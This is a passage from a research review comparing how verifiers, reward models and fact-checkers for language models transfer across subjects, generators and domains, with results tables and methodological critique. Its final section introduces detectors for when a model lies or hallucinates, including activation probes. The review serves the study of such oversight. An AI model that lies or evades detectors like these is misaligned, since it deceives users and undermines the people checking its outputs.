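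They trained it on repairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote with the OpenHands scaffold, and tested it on 1,340 repairs from four other combinations of model and scaffold. It judged 72.2 percent of them correctly, versus 61.9 percent for its base model without special training. Several verifiers that read runs did worse on these repairs. Part of the lead may come from seeing four repairs together, which raised the base model's accuracy by 6 points before any training. GPT-5 reached 76.2 percent with only a prompt.

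Older verifiers can appear to fail on newer agents simply because the agents' runs are too long for them to process. When Shum and colleagues used the SWE-Gym verifier to choose among 32 runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the chosen runs solved 65.4 percent of issues, slightly below the 67.0 percent the agent solved in a single attempt. Runs chosen by their own verifier solved 74.6 percent. But earlier verifiers could generally process only about 32,000 tokens, and newer agents' runs are often longer. With that limit, Shum and colleagues' verifier could score only 12.5 percent of runs, and the share of issues solved fell to 67.4 percent. The same limit may be the main reason the SWE-Gym verifier did badly.

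The kind of label may also matter. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained verifiers on records of people using OpenHands. They trained one version only on whether the agent's code survived into the final project. When it chose among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it did 7.0 points better than random choice, but with attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 it did 8.1 points worse.

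Another version also learned to predict 24 features of the interaction, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. It beat random choice with both models, by 3.9 and 2.6 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that training a verifier to predict these features makes it less dependent on one generator. The evidence is mixed, though. Of two other versions trained to predict the same features, one did 1.2 points worse than random choice with Opus, and the other did only 0.4 points better.

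Wang and colleagues also found that a verifier trained only on benchmark runs could not predict whether code would survive in real projects. Its AUC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, while the best verifier trained on real use reached 0.69. They take this as evidence that benchmark training does not transfer to real use. But the same verifier also did worse than random at choosing among eight attempts on a benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Too little training data could explain both failures, since the verifier trained on only 4,238 runs and Shum and colleagues found that verifiers with fewer than 5,000 training examples could do worse as the number of candidates grew.

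## From mathematics to law, biology and other subjects

A verifier trained on mathematics may have learned a general skill, such as checking whether each step follows from the last, or a narrow one, such as spotting bad arithmetic. Only the general skill would help with a question about contract law. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several mathematics step-checkers on 14 subjects.

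### Mathematics checkers outside mathematics

The researchers drew about 150 questions per subject from MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice collection that Singh and colleagues also used. For the results below, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each question. The researchers used each solution's lowest step score as its overall score and chose the answer by weighted majority vote.

The table shows the accuracy of a plain majority vote and the points each verifier added to it. Math-Shepherd is one of the step-checkers that failed in mathematical search. The PRM800K verifier is the one with a Qwen base, which was much better at finding errors. Zeng and colleagues trained the VersaPRM verifier on all 14 subjects.

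| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | PRM800K verifier | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 | +7.46 |
| Business | 61.34% | +0.87 | +1.68 | +3.16 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 0.00 | +0.31 | +4.62 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 | +4.30 |
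| History | 49.20% | +0.67 | +0.20 | +1.47 |
| All 14 subjects | 57.15% | +0.51 | +1.02 | +4.07 |

The PRM800K verifier added 4.80 points over the majority vote in mathematics and 2.00 in chemistry, but only about a third of a point in law and philosophy. In law, that is about half a question out of 145, even though the majority vote got barely a third of the questions right and so left plenty of room for improvement. The verifier did better in business than in biology or computer science (+0.33), which suggests that the skill that transfers is mainly checking calculations.

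The paper's abstract gives different figures for law. It lists a gain of 1.3 points for the Qwen-based verifier, but in the detailed results for 16 solutions, that is Math-Shepherd's gain. The abstract's figure of 7.9 points for VersaPRM does match those results.

A weighted vote hides bad scores, which is part of the reason the mathematics checkers look harmless outside mathematics. Suppose 9 of 16 solutions give answer A and 7 give answer B, and the checker's scores are random with an average of 0.5. A then leads by about 4.5 to 3.5 and usually still wins, so a useless checker roughly reproduces the majority vote. Best-of-N picks the single highest-scoring solution, so one overrated solution can decide the result. With this method, the open mathematics checkers failed to beat a majority vote outside mathematics, even in the group of subjects closest to it.

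### Training on fourteen subjects

To train a broader verifier, Zeng and colleagues needed step labels in subjects that had none. They took up to 500 other MMLU-Pro questions per subject and used Llama-3.1-8B to generate 16 solutions to each. They then gave each solution and the correct answer to the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which identified the first bad step, if there was one. The instructions defined a bad step as one that is wrong, hard to verify, off-topic or a dead end. The researchers labelled all earlier steps as correct and discarded everything after the bad one.

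This produced 84,098 labelled solutions to 5,750 questions. The researchers checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with the label on 83 percent of those marked sound and 70 percent of those marked faulty, so roughly a quarter of the labels are probably wrong.

Labelling without the correct answers and the definitions of good and bad steps reduced agreement on the solutions originally marked sound from 83 to 7 percent. The method therefore seems to need a set of questions with known answers in every new subject, which adds to the costs estimated in a later section.

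VersaPRM started as a Llama-3.1-8B verifier trained on PRM800K. Further training on the new solutions raised its gain over a majority vote from 1.0 to 4.1 points across all subjects, and from 1.0 to 7.9 in law. The gain in history was only 1.5 points, perhaps because history had 81 training questions. But economics had 500 questions and gained only 2.3 points, so the amount of data does not explain all the differences between subjects.

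A version built on Qwen2.5-Math did worse than the one built on Llama, although in mathematics the Qwen2.5-Math verifiers were the successful ones. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a base model specialised in mathematics lacks the general knowledge to make good use of the other subjects. Starting from a mathematics verifier instead of the plain Llama model improved results in mathematics but made little difference in other subjects.

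The broader training also helped when other models wrote the solutions. All the new training solutions came from Llama-3.1-8B, but the pattern was similar when Llama-3.1-70B wrote the test solutions. VersaPRM also slightly improved DeepSeek-R1's law answers, although R1 is a much stronger reasoning model. The researchers tested R1 only in law, with 16 solutions per question, so this is weak evidence about strong generators in general.

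### Coverage or transfer?

VersaPRM might have improved just by learning MMLU-Pro's question format and Llama's way of writing solutions. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained two more verifiers on equal amounts of the new data, one on only mathematics solutions and the other on a random mixture of subjects. Both could learn the format, but the verifier trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics too.

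The result in mathematics is more surprising. Mathematics makes up about 8 percent of the new data, so the mixture contained roughly 570 mathematics solutions, compared with 6,940 in the mathematics-only set. Training on solutions in other subjects may have helped the verifier check mathematics. However, both verifiers had already trained on PRM800K, which is all mathematics, so more mathematics data may have added little.

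These results do not show transfer to an unseen subject, because every test subject also appeared in VersaPRM's training data. Its success in law shows that training on a mixture that includes law helps with law. To test transfer, one would train a verifier on 13 subjects, test it on the fourteenth, and compare it with a verifier whose training set is the same size but includes that subject. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues, who used the same training solutions, ran this test.

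Lee and colleagues measured how much training on other subjects helps. They trained verifiers on one subject at a time and compared them, on that subject, with verifiers trained on all 14. The discriminative verifiers did much worse with single-subject training, while the generative ones did only slightly worse and sometimes better.

So a discriminative verifier for law seems to benefit a lot from solutions in other subjects. But law supplies only 9 percent of the solutions in the mixture, so the verifier trained on the mixture had about eleven times as much data as the one trained on law alone. A verifier trained on that much law might do just as well.

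### Four kinds of verifier on the same subjects

VersaPRM is a discriminative process reward model, and Lee and colleagues asked whether that is the best design for a verifier that covers many subjects. They compared four designs, all built on the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Two of the verifiers output only scores, with one scoring the whole solution and the other scoring each step. The other two write out a check before giving a verdict, one for the whole solution and the other for each step.

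The training solutions all came from Llama-3.1-8B. For the generative verifiers, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote the sample checks for consensus filtering. The table shows accuracy across the 14 subjects when each verifier picked one of 16 solutions. The last column shows how often at least one of the 16 was right.

| Generator | Majority vote | Outcome score | Step scores | Written outcome check | Written step check | Best possible |
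|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (training source) | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% | 85.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% | 90.2% |

The verifier that wrote a check of the whole solution performed best with all five generators, by 2 to 5 points. Scoring individual steps worked no better than scoring the whole solution, although it had worked better in Lee and colleagues' own mathematics experiments. They call written checks of individual steps uncompetitive, but these came second with two of the five.

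The table also gives some evidence about response shift. The written outcome check was trained on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, and for that generator it closed 44 percent of the gap between majority voting and the best possible choice. It closed between 35 and 53 percent for the other three small generators, so changing the generator did little obvious harm. For Llama-3.1-70B, it closed 22 percent, and the two verifiers that only output scores barely beat a majority vote. As before, a strong generator was harder to check than a weaker, unfamiliar one. All of these generators are far weaker than the leading models of December 2026, and score-only verifiers might be even less useful for those models.

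Written checks have an advantage that may have little to do with the verifier's training. A generative verifier can use the base model's strong reasoning to work out the answer, while a discriminative verifier has to score the solution without writing anything. The comparison covers only trained verifiers, so it does not show how well the base model would have done with just a prompt. The written outcome check is more than 100 times slower per solution, partly because its score is an average over 10 checks.

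Lee and colleagues then tested the same verifiers on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law). The written outcome check did best on GPQA-Diamond. On the medical and legal questions, both kinds of written check clearly beat both kinds of score. The written outcome check beat the written step check on SmolLM3-3B's solutions and roughly tied with it on Gemma-2-9B's.

These results are encouraging for medicine and law, but the training data included both subjects (medicine as "health"), so the tests mostly measure question shift. They also cover only two generators, because the researchers left out the others for doing so badly on these questions.

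### Why long solutions are hard for step-checkers

A step-checker has more chances to make a mistake on a longer solution. Suppose it wrongly flags 3 percent of sound steps, its mistakes are independent, and one flag is enough to reject the solution. It then accepts 86 percent of sound solutions with 5 steps (0.97 to the fifth power), but only 54 percent of those with 20 steps and 30 percent of those with 40. A verifier that judges the whole solution at once does not automatically reject more sound solutions as they get longer.

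In best-of-N, the penalty matters when the candidates differ in length. The checker has fewer chances to flag a correct step as an error in a 4-step solution than in a 20-step one, so a wrong 4-step solution may be chosen over a correct 20-step one.

Lee and colleagues derive a more general version of this argument. If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, then the logarithm of that score is a sum, and so is its error. The expected squared error of that logarithm is at least

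(σ² − 2kρ) × T,

where T is the number of steps and σ² is the average variance of the error per step. The term 2kρ allows errors in nearby steps to cancel partly: k is how many steps apart two errors can be and still be related, and ρ limits how strongly they offset each other. If the errors are independent and σ is 0.1, the typical error in the logarithm is 0.2 after 4 steps and 0.6 after 36. The final score is then off by a factor of about 1.2 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

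The paper's error bound for outcome verifiers does not grow with solution length. But this follows from assuming that the variance of their errors has a fixed limit, so the bound does not prove that these verifiers handle long solutions well.

The experiments only partly support the argument. As solutions grew longer, both step-checkers fell behind the outcome verifiers at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average solution length and gain over a majority vote was −0.61 for written step checks but −0.06 for step scores. With 14 subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in size to be statistically significant, so this comparison shows no clear sign of the predicted effect for step scores.

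Lee and colleagues also point to solutions that contain a mistake but still reach the right answer, which make up 15 percent of the cases in ProcessBench. Step-checkers do particularly badly on these because they are trained to treat everything after the first mistake as wrong. This is a problem for someone choosing an answer, who wants such a solution accepted, but not for someone auditing a proof, who wants the bad step flagged. Some of these solutions may have reached the right answer by luck rather than by correcting the mistake.

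Poor labels are another likely reason for the step-checkers' weaker results. Outcome labels come from the answer key, but the step labels for the 14 subjects came from a language model that was often wrong. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the human labels in PRM800K, the verifier that outputs step scores got much worse. This could explain why step scores beat outcome scores in mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, but not across the 14 subjects.

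Written step checks were less affected by corrupted labels, but the sample checks that passed filtering covered shorter solutions than those in the test. The researchers kept a sample step check only if its step verdicts matched the labels up to the first error, which is harder to achieve on long solutions. Only 28 percent of the sample step checks passed, compared with 51 percent of the sample outcome checks.

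But filtering seems to be only a small part of the problem. A looser rule kept 45.5 percent of the sample step checks and reduced the mismatch in length by about a third, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

### Generative verifiers trained only on mathematics

The best evidence on how verifiers perform in subjects missing from their training comes from verifiers trained only on mathematics. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built ThinkPRM, a generative verifier that checks a solution step by step. To train it, they had QwQ-32B-Preview write checks of PRM800K solutions and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels, covering about 8,000 steps. For comparison, they trained a discriminative verifier from the same base model on all 712,000 step labels.

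ThinkPRM did 8 points better than the discriminative verifier on 86 graduate-level physics questions from GPQA, a difference of about seven questions. Qwen2.5-32B generated the solutions. The discriminative verifier's accuracy dropped sharply when it had to choose among 32 solutions, which suggests that it gave its highest scores to wrong answers. ThinkPRM also did better on programming problems.

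The 1,000 training examples probably didn't teach ThinkPRM much mathematics. Before this training, the base models often repeated themselves endlessly, tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, or ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Training fixed most of these problems. ThinkPRM may therefore have learned mainly a procedure for checking, which would work in any subject the base model already knows. That would fit the finding by Zeng and colleagues that a base model specialised in mathematics is a poor starting point for a verifier of many subjects.

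ThinkPRM writes out a check of each step. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, this design did no better than plain scores with most generators. The two results are compatible, because Lee and colleagues trained their discriminative verifiers on all 14 subjects, while the one Khalifa and colleagues used was trained only on mathematics. Written checks may help most when the subject is missing from the training data. The evidence for this is weak, though, since physics is also the subject where ordinary mathematics checkers transferred best. A similar test in law or history would be more informative.

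In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a related kind of model, the value model. A value model reads a partial solution and predicts how likely the generator is to reach the right answer. They trained two versions on DeepScaleR mathematics problems, one that reasons in writing before giving a number and one that outputs only the number. The table shows the mean squared error of both versions' predictions.

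| Test problems | Number only | Written reasoning | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (same as training) | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500 | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science) | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

Written reasoning helped more on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones. But both versions made smaller errors on GPQA than on the mathematics they had trained on, so the change of subject did not make prediction harder overall. This may be because the generator's chances of success varied less from question to question on GPQA. A value model has to judge the generator's ability as well as the solution, so the result may not apply fully to verifiers.

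Some verifiers have an easier task because they can see the correct answer and only have to decide whether a response matches it. This can still be difficult when the answer is a sentence rather than a number. On general questions, *RLPR* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a verifier trained for general subjects. In mathematics, the rule-based checker did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.92 for the trained verifier.

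*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) reports the more encouraging result that a 7-billion-parameter verifier of this kind extends to two question collections outside its training data. Comparing a response with an answer key probably takes less knowledge of the subject than judging the reasoning, so this kind of verifier should transfer more easily. However, it can't be used on questions that nobody has answered yet.

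### Fact-checking across domains

A fact-checking system has to find its own evidence before it can judge a claim. It searches a collection of documents, then decides whether they support the claim, refute it or leave the matter open. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared nine methods, including random guessing, on four datasets:

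- AVeriTeC has real-world claims, many of them political, with evidence from the open web.
- SciFact has claims written by experts, with evidence from 5,183 research abstracts.
- ClimateCheck has claims about the climate from social media, with evidence from 394,269 scientific abstracts.
- ClimateFEVER has real-world claims about the climate, with evidence from Wikipedia.

Of the nine methods, the real tests of transfer are SANCTUARY and AIC CTU, the two top systems in a 2025 competition based on AVeriTeC. The simple classifiers don't test transfer because the researchers retrained them on each dataset, and these classifiers saw only the claims, without evidence. The researchers also tested two Llama models using only a prompt.

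The table shows macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the different verdicts so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

| Method | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Word-frequency classifier, retrained each time | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, claim only | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
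| Llama-3.1-70B with retrieved evidence | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| SANCTUARY | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| AIC CTU | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

SANCTUARY scored 31.5 on ClimateCheck, slightly worse than guessing, but 70.0 on SciFact. Its SciFact score was 37 points above random guessing, compared with 25 points on AVeriTeC, the dataset used in the competition, so the change of domain did not always hurt. SANCTUARY seems to do better on expert-written claims about published research than on political claims from the web.

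The ClimateCheck results also exaggerate the failure. The word-frequency classifier scored 59.5 on that dataset without seeing any evidence, so the wording of a claim must often give away the verdict. A classifier retrained on ClimateCheck can learn these clues, which gives it an advantage over systems trained on other data. The labels are also noisy. When two AI models reviewed 40 apparent errors from the four datasets, both judged that 38 percent were labelling mistakes or debatable cases. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat differences of less than about 5 points as noise.

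Much of the failure on ClimateCheck occurred during search, before the systems judged anything. SANCTUARY's top five search results contained 65 percent of the relevant documents on SciFact but only 12 percent on ClimateCheck. The ClimateCheck collection is 76 times larger than SciFact's, and its claims come from social media, where people rarely use the vocabulary of scientific abstracts.

Poor evidence can make a checker less accurate than no evidence. On ClimateCheck, giving Llama-3.1-70B the retrieved documents lowered its accuracy from 54 to 35 percent, and a leading commercial model also did worse with them. When the researchers replaced the search results with documents that people had marked as relevant, the two Llama models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets. A developer moving such a system to a new domain may therefore gain more from improving its search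 than from retraining the part that gives the verdict.

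## Between mathematics and code

Mathematics step-checkers added little in law and philosophy, but code may be closer to what they were trained on. Mathematical solutions and programs both depend on exact steps, and one wrong step can ruin the rest. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on code, then used both to choose programs.

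Both verifiers started from Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model. Unlike the test-writing verifiers described earlier, they read the generator's work without running any code. Each picked one of eight responses, or one of four when the generator was QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems require short Python functions, LiveCodeBench uses programming-contest problems, and BigCodeBench tasks rely on software libraries. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

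| Generator | Selection method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | One attempt | 81.1 | 72.2 | 14.2 | 49.0 |
| | Majority vote | 81.5 | 73.7 | 15.6 | 50.7 |
| | Mathematics verifier | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| | Code verifier | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | One attempt | 82.9 | 77.0 | 25.8 | 57.5 |
| | Majority vote | 85.8 | 77.6 | 28.2 | 59.4 |
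| | Mathematics verifier | 91.5 | 78.8 | 30.3 | 60.1 |
| | Code verifier | 89.0 | 78.4 | 29.7 | 60.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | One attempt | 84.8 | 70.9 | 36.1 | 54.3 |
| | Majority vote | 86.8 | 76.0 | 40.1 | 54.6 |
| | Mathematics verifier | 89.6 | 76.2 | 41.9 | 54.2 |
| | Code verifier | 86.0 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 53.1 |

The mathematics verifier did better than the code verifier in eight of the 12 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in two. Its average lead was 0.9 points. Its largest lead was on LiveCodeBench with the 7B generator, and the code verifier's largest was on MBPP+ with QwQ. Chen and colleagues conclude that mathematics training transfers well to code.

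Both verifiers helped less with stronger generators. The mathematics verifier's average gain over a majority vote was 4.7 points with the 7B generator, 2.4 with the 32B one and 1.1 with QwQ, although there were also fewer QwQ responses to choose from.

### Similar reasoning patterns

Chen and colleagues suggest that the verifiers favour similar reasoning patterns whatever the subject. In one of their examples, responses that rethink an earlier step get higher scores.

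To test the idea, they passed each response through a reference model and calculated

|weight × gradient|

for each of the model's weights. The gradient measures how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in that weight. The results form a long list of numbers, a kind of fingerprint of the response, and two responses count as similar if their fingerprints have similar proportions. The researchers then compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's responses to mathematics problems with its responses to code problems, before and after selection by a verifier.

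| Mathematics responses | Code responses | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | Unselected | 26.75 |
| Selected | Unselected | 29.07 |
| Unselected | Selected | 29.42 |
| Selected | Selected | 30.95 |

Selection made the two groups more alike, but that does not show that the verifiers were detecting a shared pattern. Selected responses are more often correct, and correct responses may resemble one another more than wrong ones do. A comparison with randomly chosen correct responses would have tested this explanation.

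The numbers also don't quite fit the explanation. Selecting only the mathematics responses raised similarity by 2.3, selecting only the code responses raised it by 2.7, and selecting both raised it by 4.2. If both selections had favoured the same pattern, selecting both should have raised it by more than the sum of the separate increases, 5.0, because the selected responses would also have moved towards each other. The shortfall is small and the paper gives no margins of error, so this doesn't rule out a shared pattern.

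### Base model, labels or noise?

Qwen2.5-72B could read and write code before verifier training, so training on mathematics or code may only have taught it to turn that knowledge into scores. Chen and colleagues did not test the model without verifier training, so their results do not show how much either verifier gained from its training data.

Verifiers with smaller base models transferred less well. Khalifa and colleagues tested several on 200 LiveCodeBench problems, with solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The 7B Qwen step-checker, which had done well in mathematics, did poorly. The team's own score-only verifier, trained on PRM800K, scored 4.5 points (nine problems) lower than ThinkPRM, which writes out its checks. A 72B general model probably has more programming knowledge than these verifiers' base models. That would explain why these results conflict with Chen and colleagues', but the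 experiments also differ in other ways.

Label quality is another possible explanation. The mathematics data combined PRM800K's human labels with Math-Shepherd's automatic ones, and a filter kept only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. The filtered data produced a better verifier than the same amount of data from either source alone. For code, a language model wrote solutions to problems from three collections, and a language model also labelled them. A code verifier trained on equally good labels might therefore have beaten the mathematics verifier on code.

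Many of the differences are also small enough to be noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of about 4 points on HumanEval's 164 problems for a model that solves half of them. At the accuracies in the table, the same formula gives 2 to 3 points. The mathematics verifier's leads on HumanEval+ are about three, four and six problems.

Comparing the verifiers problem by problem would reduce the noise, but the paper reports only totals. Even the six-problem lead would be statistically significant only if the mathematics verifier picked a correct program on every problem where the code verifier did. The 3.9-point lead on LiveCodeBench is harder to assess because the paper does not give the number of problems.

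The experiment gives some evidence that a mathematics-trained verifier can be useful on code, since this one beat majority voting in 11 of 12 comparisons. But majority voting may be a weak baseline here, because correct programs rarely match word for word. The experiment also does not show that mathematics data is as good as code data for checking code, let alone better.

### From code to chat and mathematics

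Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*, report transfer in the opposite direction. They trained a reward model, CodeScaler, on about 52,600 pairs of correct and incorrect programs, plus pairs in which the wrong program solved a different problem. They tested it on RM-Bench, where a reward model must give the better of two answers the higher score.

| Reward model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
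|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (starting model) | 80.6 | 75.0 | 73.6 | 96.5 |
| CodeScaler 8B | 83.0 | 79.9 | 76.9 | 96.4 |
| AceCodeRM 7B | 66.7 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 89.9 |
| AceCodeRM 32B | 73.7 | 70.5 | 72.1 | 88.0 |

CodeScaler's mathematics score improved by 4.9 points, more than its code score. But CodeScaler started as a strong general reward model that could already judge chat and mathematics, and the code training only added to that ability. AceCodeRM, another reward model made for code, did worse than CodeScaler's starting model in all four categories, even with 32 billion parameters. How well a reward model works across domains seems to depend heavily on the model it was trained from.

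It is also unclear whether training on code in particular caused the improvement. The researchers did not test whether training the same starting model on an equal amount of mathematics or chat data would have helped as much. CodeScaler's gain was largest on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where its score rose from 67.0 to 71.8. In those pairs the worse answer has the more elaborate style, so the extra training may have taught the model to give less weight to style, which would help in any subject without any improvement in reasoning.

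*ReCode* (2025) used a reward model from its code experiments to help train a mathematics model, which performed 7.4 percent better, in relative terms, than one trained without rewards for the reasoning process. The baselines did not include a reward model trained on mathematics, so the benefit of training the reward model on code is again uncertain.

### From symbolic puzzles to mathematics

If the verifiers share a skill in formal reasoning, training on logic puzzles alone should teach some of it. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, generated puzzle solutions with a program that can prove each step. They inserted an error at a chosen step, recalculated everything after it, and translated the solution into plain English. In one puzzle, exactly one of two statements about a character is true. The correct solution rules out one statement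 and concludes that the other is true, while the corrupted solution concludes that both are false.

Chi and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B on these solutions and tested it on ProcessBench, the mathematical error-finding test. Its average F1 score rose from 4.1 without training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. That is still below the mathematics step-checkers discussed earlier, which all scored at least 26.6. Chi and Wang call the transfer preliminary.

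Some of the rise may come from a better cutoff rather than better reasoning. A verifier that accepts nearly everything gets an F1 score close to zero, even if it gives wrong steps slightly lower scores than correct ones. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, also measured the same untrained Llama model on ProcessBench with AUC, which does not depend on a cutoff. It scored 0.67, where guessing would give 0.50, so it could already distinguish many correct steps from wrong ones before it was trained on the puzzles.

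The results on logic tasks are also weaker than the paper suggests. It reports that the Llama verifier beat a majority vote across seven tasks, by 0.591 to 0.574. But the majority vote's scores on the individual tasks in the paper average 0.609, which is higher than the verifier's average.

Kamoi and colleagues found clearer gains. They trained verifiers on 40,000 steps of formal logic and formal proofs that two mechanical proof checkers had labelled. AUC on ProcessBench rose from 0.67 to 0.77 for the Llama verifier and from 0.76 to 0.86 for one built on Qwen2.5-7B. Because AUC does not depend on the cutoff, these verifiers must have become better at ranking steps.

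Half of the training steps, though, came from proofs about school-level word problems, so this is not purely transfer from logic to mathematics. A version trained only on logic did no better than the untrained model at choosing GSM8K solutions (86.8 versus 87.6 percent). Formal training can also make a verifier too strict. In one example, the Llama verifier's score for a step fell from 1.00 to 0.68 after training, apparently because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44.

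### Shared reasoning or missing knowledge?

Training a verifier on mathematics may help it check code because it can check much of the work in both subjects using only the text it is given. It has to track values, apply definitions and notice missing cases. Checking legal work often requires knowing a rule that is missing from the problem.

Suppose a seller offers a car by letter. The buyer posts an acceptance on Monday, the seller's withdrawal reaches the buyer on Tuesday, and the acceptance reaches the seller on Wednesday. In one possible solution, an acceptance takes effect only when it arrives, so the withdrawal came first and there is no contract. The reasoning is valid, but the premise is wrong in traditional common law, where a posted acceptance usually takes effect when it is posted. A verifier that checked only the logic would accept the solution.

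Some of Kamoi and colleagues' results support this explanation. They used four versions of Llama-3.1-8B as verifiers to choose among seven solutions to each problem, on problems unlike their training data. The language tasks involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the puzzles involve schedules, swapped objects and sorting words. The general questions come from MMLU-Pro, excluding mathematics, and depend more on knowledge.

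| Verifier | Training subject | Language inference | Puzzles | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | None | 47.8% | 74.0% | 56.8% |
| RLHFlow-Mistral | Mathematics | 52.2% | 74.0% | 56.8% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek | Mathematics | 50.8% | 77.2% | 57.6% |
| Kamoi and colleagues' verifier | Formal logic and proofs | 55.6% | 80.0% | 54.8% |

Training on mathematics or logic improved results on language inference in every case and on the puzzles in two of three, but it made no significant difference on the general questions. The RLHFlow verifiers improved even though they were poor at finding errors in mathematics.

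The verifiers in the Qwen group showed nearly the opposite pattern. Three mathematics step-checkers did slightly worse than untrained Qwen2.5-7B on language inference and puzzles, and slightly better on the general questions. On the scheduling puzzles, which need no outside facts, they scored 82 to 86 percent, and the untrained model scored 91 percent. But these step-checkers were built on base models specialised in mathematics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of verifier training.

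Code can also depend on outside knowledge, as when a program uses a particular library. The mathematics verifier's average gain over a majority vote was 1.3 points on BigCodeBench, compared with 4.3 on HumanEval+. The code verifier gained even less on BigCodeBench, 0.3 points, so missing knowledge may not explain the mathematics verifier's smaller gain there.

Zeng and colleagues' Llama verifier improved greatly in law after training on 14 subjects, but it is unlikely to have learned most of the necessary rules from at most 500 law questions. Llama may already have known many of them. If so, the problem in law was partly that mathematics training had not taught it to use those rules when checking.

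### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could give a mathematics verifier the relevant legal rules along with each solution. If it fails in law because it lacks legal knowledge, its gain should be much larger than with irrelevant legal text of the same length. If it can already recall the rules but does not apply them, prompting it to recall the relevant law before judging might help almost as much as supplying the rules. Giving the verifier a search tool instead would make the test more realistic. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) already let a mathematics verifier run Python while checking, partly because they consider verifiers without outside help unreliable on knowledge-heavy tasks.

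Lawyers could also sort wrong solutions into those that misstate the law and those that state it correctly but draw an invalid conclusion. A verifier with a general reasoning skill should catch many invalid conclusions even if it misses the misstatements. The same test would work for code, with errors about an obscure library replacing misstatements of law.

To separate shared reasoning from the base model's existing abilities, researchers would need to train three verifiers from the same base model, one each on mathematics, code and law, with equal amounts of data and the same labelling method. They would test the verifiers and the untrained base model on all three subjects, and repeat the training several times to measure how much the results vary between runs. If law training improved code checking as much as mathematics training did, the verifiers would probably be learning how to check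 in general. If the benefit passed between mathematics and code but not to or from law, that would be much better evidence of shared formal reasoning.

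## Lie and hallucination detectors moved to other models and tasks

The verifiers in the previous sections judge whether an output is correct. A lie detector also has to judge what the model knows, because a false statement is a lie only if the model knows it is false. Researchers usually take a model to know an answer if it gives the right one when asked plainly. A hallucination is a fabricated or unsupported claim, whatever the model knows.

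Some detectors use only a model's text or its answers to questions, so people can run them on a chatbot whose internals are secret. Others are probes, which read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe might catch a lie that can't be detected from the text, but it normally works only on the model whose activations it was trained on.

Most results below are AUCs, which here measure how well a detector ranks lies or hallucinations above honest or accurate statements. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair backwards gives 0.

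### Asking a suspected liar unrelated questions

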